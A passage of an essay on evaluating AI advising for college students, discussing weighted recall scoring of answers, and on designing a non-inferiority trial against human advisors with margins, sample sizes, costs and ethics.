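| Warn about Friday's deadline and explain how to ask for an extension | 24 | No |
| Say which document is missing and where to send it | 8 | Yes |
| Give the aid office's opening hours | 1 | Yes |

Everything in this answer is correct, so its precision (the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate) is 100 percent. Its recall (the weighted share of the necessary actions that it includes) is 9 out of 33, or 27 percent. A college that measured only precision would give the answer full marks, even though the student could lose their place in every class on Friday.

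Advisors would need to choose their own weights. Wu and colleagues picked theirs partly because those weights kept the ranking of models stable, not because a severe medical error is known to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. Advisors would also have to agree on what counts as severe when the loss is money or a year of study.

Each case should be written both in a student's words and in an advisor's. "Why do I still owe money?" and "This student's verification is incomplete and tuition is due on Friday" describe the same problem, but the second version contains most of the answer. If the assistant does much better on the advisor's version, students whose parents can't teach them the vocabulary will get less help from it. Another useful rule in Gringras's scale is to score an answer badly if it sends people to help they have already said they can't get. For example, "Contact the financial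 aid office" is not a complete answer for a student who has said they have been calling that office for two weeks.

Recall can reward answers that are too long. An assistant could score perfectly by listing 30 actions, but a worried student might do none of them. Wu and colleagues found that a penalty for length barely changed their rankings, but the readers in their study were doctors. In the trial that gave medical scenarios to members of the public, participants often failed to pick a relevant condition from a few suggestions. A college should therefore also test whether students act on the answers. It will also need another way to count the students who never asked a question, because no benchmark can include them.

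### A trial of replacement

A college that wants to know whether AI can replace its advisors needs a trial with three groups, one with a human advisor, one with an AI advisor, and one with both. The nearest precedent is again medical. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. The plans were better with AI, but the physicians left out many of the AI's good suggestions, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Pairing a person with an AI advisor does not automatically combine the strengths of both.

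That study scored written plans and did not follow any patients. Each physician could also take part in every arm, but a student chooses a first college only once. An advising trial has to assign different students to each arm and wait to see what happens to them.

Researchers should compare AI with human advisors using a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new option is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose 80 percent of students enroll with a human advisor and 79 percent with AI, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 2 points. An ordinary trial would find no significant difference, and an administrator might conclude that the human advisor is unnecessary, even though AI could be reducing enrollment by 4 students in every 100. With a margin of 3 points, AI would fail the non-inferiority test because the interval extends below −3.

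The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of the human advisor. If the advisor adds only 2 points, an AI that does nothing could pass with a margin of 3. For Bottom Line's advisors, the low end of the estimated gain in bachelor's degrees after five years is about 3.6 points. If an AI advisor must preserve at least half of that gain, the margin should be 1.8 points. Students from the groups at risk should help set the margin, since they would bear the loss it permits.

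Each vulnerable group needs its own test, because the AI can pass on average while failing one group. If the AI and the advisor are equally good, the required sample comes from the same formula as before, with the margin replacing the effect. A 3-point margin around an 80 percent enrollment rate requires about 2,800 students from the group in each arm, or 8,400 in all. A 1.8-point margin for degrees requires about 12,000 per arm. Few colleges could run either test alone, though the 11 universities that tested MAAPS had nearly 11,000 low-income or first-generation students between them.

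Several features of the design would keep omissions from disappearing:

- **Everyone counts.** Researchers should randomize students from the admissions list, before checking for phone numbers, and measure enrollment from national records. A student the AI can't reach then counts as part of the AI arm's result.
- **Staff follow up silent students.** Calling or visiting a random sample would show how many needed help. If 30 of 100 sampled students did, the true share is probably between 21 and 39 percent.
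- **The comparison lasts.** The college should keep its control group for years, as Northridge did, even if early results look good enough to give everyone the AI.

The follow-up calls are themselves a form of help, so researchers should either make them after recording the main outcome or sample both arms in the same way. If they choose the sample at random, they can also measure a call's effect by comparing the students they called with those they didn't.

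In a non-inferiority test, unlike an ordinary trial, anything that makes the arms more alike makes it easier for the AI to pass. If students in the AI arm get advice from a sympathetic teacher, and students in the human arm ask ChatGPT at home, the difference between the arms will shrink. The AI may then pass because students in both arms had human guidance. Researchers should therefore record all the help that students in each arm receive.

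Two arms can also have similar results because neither worked. The additional advisors in MAAPS had no effect on degrees, so matching their results would not have shown that an AI was useful. Where students currently get no advising, a fourth arm without advising would show whether the trial's human advisors made any difference.

### The cost, and who goes without

Human advisors would be the largest expense. Two of the arms include a human advisor, so with 2,800 students per arm, the college would have to advise 5,600 students. That would cost about $3 million at the rate for California's remote advisors ($529 per student), or about $12 million at the rate Bottom Line spends before college ($2,145 per student). Colleges that already employ advisors would be paying much of this anyway.

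Keeping some human help may cost less than an all-or-nothing comparison suggests. In the example of 1,000 students, only the 140 whom the chatbot could not reach lost an advisor. Giving each of them a remote advisor at California's price would cost about $74,000, compared with $529,000 for all 1,000. But a remote advisor might have as much trouble reaching them as the chatbot did, and finding them in person could cost more.

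Taking an advisor away from randomly chosen students is harder to justify than withholding a chatbot, so the fairest place for the trial is a program with more eligible applicants than its advisors can serve, as Bottom Line had. A lottery would decide who gets a human advisor, and students in the AI arm would otherwise have had neither, so nobody would lose an advisor. The result would apply most directly to similar programs, and less to a college where every student already has an advisor they know.

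Wu and colleagues argue that any judgment of AI's risks must include the harm of leaving things as they are. A high school with no counselor could reasonably start offering an AI advisor now and randomize only the order in which classes get it, so that no student waits longer than the school's capacity requires.

Students in every arm should keep the help they are owed, including the person who answers questions about federal loans. If a student in the AI arm faces an emergency, such as losing their place over an unpaid bill, staff should step in, and the researchers should record the rescue as a failure of the AI advisor. Otherwise the student's continued enrollment would count in the AI's favor, even though a person made it possible.
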